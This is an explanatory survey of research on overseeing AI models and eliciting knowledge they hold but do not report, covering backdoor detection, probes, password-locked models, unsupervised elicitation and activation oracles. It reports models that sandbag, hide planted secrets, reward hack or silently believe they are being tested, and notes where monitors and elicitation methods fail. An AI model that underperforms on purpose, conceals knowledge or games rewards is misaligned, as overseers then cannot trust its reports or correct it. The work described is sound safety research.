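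Detection can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of tests to its input to produce an output. An attacker who wants to change the output on only a few inputs needs an unusually long series of tests, so a defender can detect the change by counting the tests applied to a suspicious input, without learning the tree. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that, in a theoretical setting where programs can call a shared random function, some classes of functions allow efficient detection but not efficient learning.

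Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all programs of polynomial size. This result assumes a deliberate attacker, and the paper describes the attacker's construction as unlikely to arise in ordinary training. Developers also have the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks.

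### Whether real questions are this hard

The main objection to the three-premise argument is that nobody has shown that a real oversight question has this form. The hard examples in the theorems contain ciphers or other specially built problems. Deciding whether a business plan is fraudulent or a drug is dangerous may be hard because information is missing or people disagree about what counts as harm, and neither difficulty is computational. The third premise also requires the overseer to do no better than guessing, but real overseers usually do somewhat better.

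Barnes and Christiano did not expect their cryptographic example to defeat a debate. The dishonest debater in it claims that a 2,048-bit number has no prime factors, arguing that it has none below some number X and none above it. An honest debater could explain to the judge that factors are known to be hard to find, so failing to point to one proves little. Barnes and Christiano worried more about the physics arguments, which the judge had no such reason to distrust.

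Those physics debates are the best evidence that something similar happens without a cipher, but they covered a limited set of questions and the debaters were people. Irving said in 2025 that later experiments on overseeing AI had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem.

A weaker version of the third premise is much easier to believe. In this version, the overseer just doesn't have enough time to work out the answer, as when one engineer has a day to review a million lines of code. This requires no hardness assumption, and AI systems that write large programs already create such situations. But better tools, more reviewers or help from other AI systems could solve this problem, whereas under the original premise no efficient method of analyzing the same data would be enough.

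## Knowledge a trained model has but does not report

An overseer who can't work out an answer may still be able to get it from a model that has already learned it. Researchers can try other prompts, train a classifier on the model's internal activity, have a second model translate that activity into words, or fine-tune the model a little. But any of these methods could add the knowledge it seems to uncover, so it is hard to show that the model already had the answer.

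*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally suggests that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For example, asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't. The ability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out. Researchers using the other methods also have to work out how much the method itself contributed to the result.

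### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity, using examples with known labels. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs, the network seems to represent that distinction. But a powerful probe might use the network's activity only to identify each word, then give the part of speech it memorized for that word during its own training.

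In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorize. They studied ELMo, an early language network, and trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. ELMo can't have learned the random labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing them. They call predicting the random labels a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

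| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real labels, but the largest is nearly as accurate on random labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes words easier to recognize.

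Control tasks can mislead, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt and found that it learned 74.48 percent of the random labels. By that measure, it was the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. A network that makes words easy to tell apart also makes any labels attached to them easier to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for judging a probe.

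### Why more accurate probes aren't always better

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues against preferring simple probes. If probing means estimating the mutual information between a network's activity and a property such as part of speech, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that finds grammar in the activity and one that works out the grammar on its own.

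The result of a perfect probe is known in advance. Google's BERT computes its internal activity from a sentence, so by the data processing inequality the activity can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activity, one could in principle recover the sentence from the activity, so the activity can't contain less either. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

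Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues also show that a real probe's results depend on how easily it can extract information. For Turkish, a probe that received only a standard vector for each word, without its context, was left with 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech. A probe that received BERT's activity was left with 0.36 bits. BERT's activity also identifies the word, so it can't contain less information about the part of speech, but the probe had more trouble extracting it. They therefore recommend studying ease of extraction. They knew of no attempt to define it, except possibly the paper by Xu and colleagues that introduced predictive V-information.

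V-information answers the objection by fixing the family of probes in advance. For example, a linear probe can't tell from two raw bits whether exactly one of them is 1. If a linear probe can tell from a network's hidden layer, the network must have done the part of the computation that the probe couldn't. Researchers should therefore compare what one family of probes can extract from the network's activity with what the same family can extract from the raw input.

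The choice of probe family still matters, and counting layers isn't enough to define a simple one, because a probe with one hidden layer can represent almost any function if the layer is wide enough. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) cites several studies that raise this problem. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change or remove it and see whether the network's output changes.

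### Facts that a model ranks first but never states

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a linear probe to compare what models represent with what they say. They define knowledge of a fact by how well a method of scoring answers separates right ones from wrong ones:

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs).

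An external score uses only the probabilities a model gives to words, such as the probability of producing an answer, or of saying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score may also use the model's internal activity. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K over many facts than every external score does.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 had two correct answers to rank, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. K is the fraction of these pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. "BMW" came first when the answers were ranked by the model's probability of producing them, and K was 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave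 a K of 5/8. A probe on the model's activity ranked both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, for a K of 1.

The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. The probe beat the best external score for every model and type of question. Its K was 40 percent higher on average, such as 0.7 instead of 0.5. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Meta's Llama, largely because Llama was good at judging answers when asked.

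For 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2 percent under a stricter count, which included only questions where no sampled answer was correct and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1 percent.

The probe had an advantage over the external scores because it was trained on correct and incorrect answers to about 2,000 other questions. Those labels contained no information about who makes the Volvo B58, but the probe could learn from them how to use what the model represents. Most of the correct answers in its training data were ones the model preferred. If the probe had only learned to recognize preferred answers, it would have given a low rank to an answer the model never produced, so it must have learned more than that.

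Gekhman and colleagues tested only three external scores, the only ones they could, but their definition covers all possible external scores. A better question might have closed some of the gap. Some perfect rankings could also be due to luck. If a question had only 19 different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the correct answer first 1 time in 20. The average gap in K is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on rare perfect rankings.

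Knowledge of this kind is also hard to use. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7 percent, from 21.2 percent for the model's default answers. Adding missing correct answers to the list raised it to 32.0 percent, but this required someone to know the answers already. The models could recognize facts they couldn't recall, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite biographies but not answer questions about them.

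### Abilities behind a password

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities as well as facts. Greenblatt and colleagues wanted to know when it works, but they had few natural examples of models that fail to show an ability they have. So they trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the ability without the password by fine-tuning.

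For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to restore most of the model's performance. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from and is easier to memorize.

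Training on examples from one recognizable group of problems also restored performance on other groups. Training on one task could unlock abilities that the researchers had hidden behind a different password. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognize good answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, unless the examples it started from were too poor.

Examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model, worked less well. Training on them made the locked models better than Llama 7B, but no number of examples brought them up to their performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is probably a case of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a student outperforms its supervisor without reaching its own limit. This matters most for an AI with more knowledge than people have, since nobody could write good examples for it to imitate. Fine-tuning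 could then fail to restore an ability, and evaluators might conclude that the model lacked it.

More recent work still relies on correct answers. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) studies sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. It describes fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations as a strong method and the most widely adopted one. It also restores hidden abilities by intervening on selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. But it uses up to 400 questions with known answers to train and adjust the methods it compares.

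### Elicitation without labels

Researchers have looked for ways to elicit a model's knowledge without using any correct answers, for questions that nobody can answer. In 2022, Collin Burns and three co-authors proposed an influential method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a claim and its denial can't both be true.

The method turns each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and records the model's activity for each. It subtracts the average activity of all the "yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for the "no" statements, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. It then trains a probe to give a probability p₊ to the "yes" statement and p₋ to the "no" statement, with the loss

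(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term prevents the probe from giving 50 percent to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, and two of 0.9 give a loss of 1.45.

The loss does not depend on which statements are true. A probe that gives every false statement a probability of 1 and every true one a probability of 0 has a perfect loss, so someone still has to decide which end of the scale means "true". Many other features also fit. If each prompt mentions what a character called Alice thinks, a probe that gives 1 to the answer Alice prefers and 0 to the other has a perfect loss too. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that this happens in practice, with CCS finding the character's opinion instead of the correct answer. A perfect loss is therefore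 not enough to identify the truth, just as the diamond's owner could not distinguish an honest reporter from an evaluation simulator.

In 2025, Anthropic introduced internal coherence maximization, which uses the whole model instead of a probe. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. Without the ban on contradictions, labeling everything "true" would do very well, since every label would be easy to predict. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels this search finds. On small training sets, this has matched fine-tuning on correct labels, according to *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026).

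Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test datasets make methods such as CCS look better than they are. In those datasets, truth is the most noticeable difference between examples, true and false cases are about equally common, and every question has an answer the model can give. The team built datasets without these advantages and tested CCS and several other methods on them, using Llama models. They replaced internal coherence maximization with a method that needs less computation. It repeatedly puts the model's own labels into its prompt and has it label the examples again. Earlier work had found that the two methods produce about equally accurate labels.

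The methods can pick up a more noticeable feature instead of correctness. In one test, they chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. Adding a statement to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2. On a set of political statements, almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the question in the prompt was whether they were factually correct.

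**Unbalanced data.** The methods also had to detect malicious computer commands after training on sets in which 99 or 100 percent of the commands were safe. Canavan and colleagues measured how often each method scored a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, where guessing would give 50 percent. Only one method exceeded 75 percent, a probe trained only on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 87 percent with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters, but only 67 percent with one of 8 billion. On the mathematics problems, however, imbalance did not hurt CCS, which did at least as well when all its training examples were wrong as when half of them were.

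**Impossible questions.** A good method should give low-confidence scores when a question has no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments and found that the methods scored both with about equal confidence, including methods that were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

Combining several probes, or adding easy questions with known answers, helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, so their results don't directly show how well Anthropic's full procedure would hold up. They also point out that failures could go unnoticed in real use, because people would use these methods when they have no correct answers to check the results against.

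### Translating internal activity into words

A probe answers only the question it was trained on. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions in ordinary English about the internal activity of another model, usually a fine-tuned copy of the same one. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add a vector v from the other model to the oracle's own internal state h, scaled to the same length:

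h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The oracle learned from about a million examples. Some contained questions about a model's system prompt, some contained yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to give the words that came just before or after the text that produced the activity.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracles named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses a model's internal activity. Other models followed a secret instruction that their prompts contained in encoded form, and the oracles scored 59 percent on these, compared with 52. A third set of models hid what they had learned about the user's gender, and the oracles beat the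 earlier internal methods on these too.

A much simpler method was often competitive with the oracles. Cywiński and colleagues had started the model's reply with words such as "The secret is" and let the model finish the sentence. The oracles matched or beat the best methods of this kind, which need no access to internal activity, on only two of the three sets.

An oracle is a very powerful probe because it is a language model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle could reconstruct the original text from the model's activations and answer from that text, without revealing anything about the model's internal processing. The secret words help rule this out because they didn't appear in the prompts. The encoded instructions are weaker evidence because an oracle that reconstructed the prompt might be able to decode them.

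In another test that avoids this problem, Karvonen and colleagues taught models the favorite foods, sports and other details of 100 invented people. Oracles for three open models were then given the activity from a prompt containing only a person's name. They got about 14 percent of the details right, versus about 5 percent for the same models without oracle training. The fine-tuned models answered correctly over 80 percent of the time when asked directly. An oracle's failure to find something is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know it. The oracles also often gave wrong answers without any sign of doubt, because nobody had trained them to express uncertainty.

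Anthropic has since developed a method that needs no questions or labels (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One network describes a model's internal activity in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activity from the description. The two train together to make the rebuilt activity as accurate as possible. For this to work, a description has to contain a lot of information, but the training doesn't directly reward it for being true or easy to understand. The researchers still found that the descriptions became more informative during training.

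The researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, although nobody had planted this belief. The researchers supported this conclusion with other methods.

Such tools are becoming more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic's production monitors now build on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

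### From planted secrets to natural knowledge

Researchers usually test elicitation methods on secrets they planted in a model, because otherwise they don't know what a method should find. There are several reasons to doubt that success on these tests will carry over to what a model learns in ordinary training.

Planted behavior may be easier to find because training a model on one narrow subject can leave a strong trace in its activity, whatever the prompt is about. Cywiński and colleagues reduced this risk by making ordinary conversation 90 percent of the training data for two of their three sets. But Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their models differ from the originals in only a few ways, whereas a company's full training process changes a model in many ways at once.

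A password lock may also be unusually easy to remove. The password switches a model between two complete ways of behaving, and fine-tuning on examples of one task can unlock another, which suggests that fine-tuning flips a general switch. A model that fails to report something for another reason may have no such switch. However, Greenblatt and colleagues got broadly similar results when they trained small models with a password from the start, so the lock doesn't have to be added late in training, though they tested this only on a toy task.

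In other respects, planted secrets may be harder to find than natural knowledge, because researchers trained some of these models to deny what they knew. A model that fails to recall who makes a bus was not trained to hide the answer. In theory, a model could also have hidden behavior that no efficient test can find.

The natural cases, in which researchers did not plant the knowledge, are encouraging but cover a narrow range. Gekhman and colleagues could check the answers because the facts were public. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn a reward, and probes that can detect it. The record of a task often shows whether a model cheated, so people can measure how well such a probe works. The signal might still represent something that usually goes with cheating, such as an easily exploited test, rather than the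 model's recognition that it is cheating.

In the example of the diamond in the vault, nobody could check the answer in the cases that matter. A researcher would have to assume that a method that works on checkable facts, or on planted secrets, also works in those cases. This assumption is more plausible if the model represents checkable and uncheckable facts in the same way, but Herrmann and Levinstein found reasons to doubt that models represent truth uniformly even across ordinary subjects.

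False alarms are another problem. Every model in the secret-keeping tests had a secret, so the tests don't show how often an oracle would report one that doesn't exist. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models hide something, and a tool detects 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It would flag about 59 models, only 9 of them correctly. An auditor would need independent evidence about each flagged model, as Anthropic's researchers had for Claude Opus 4.6.
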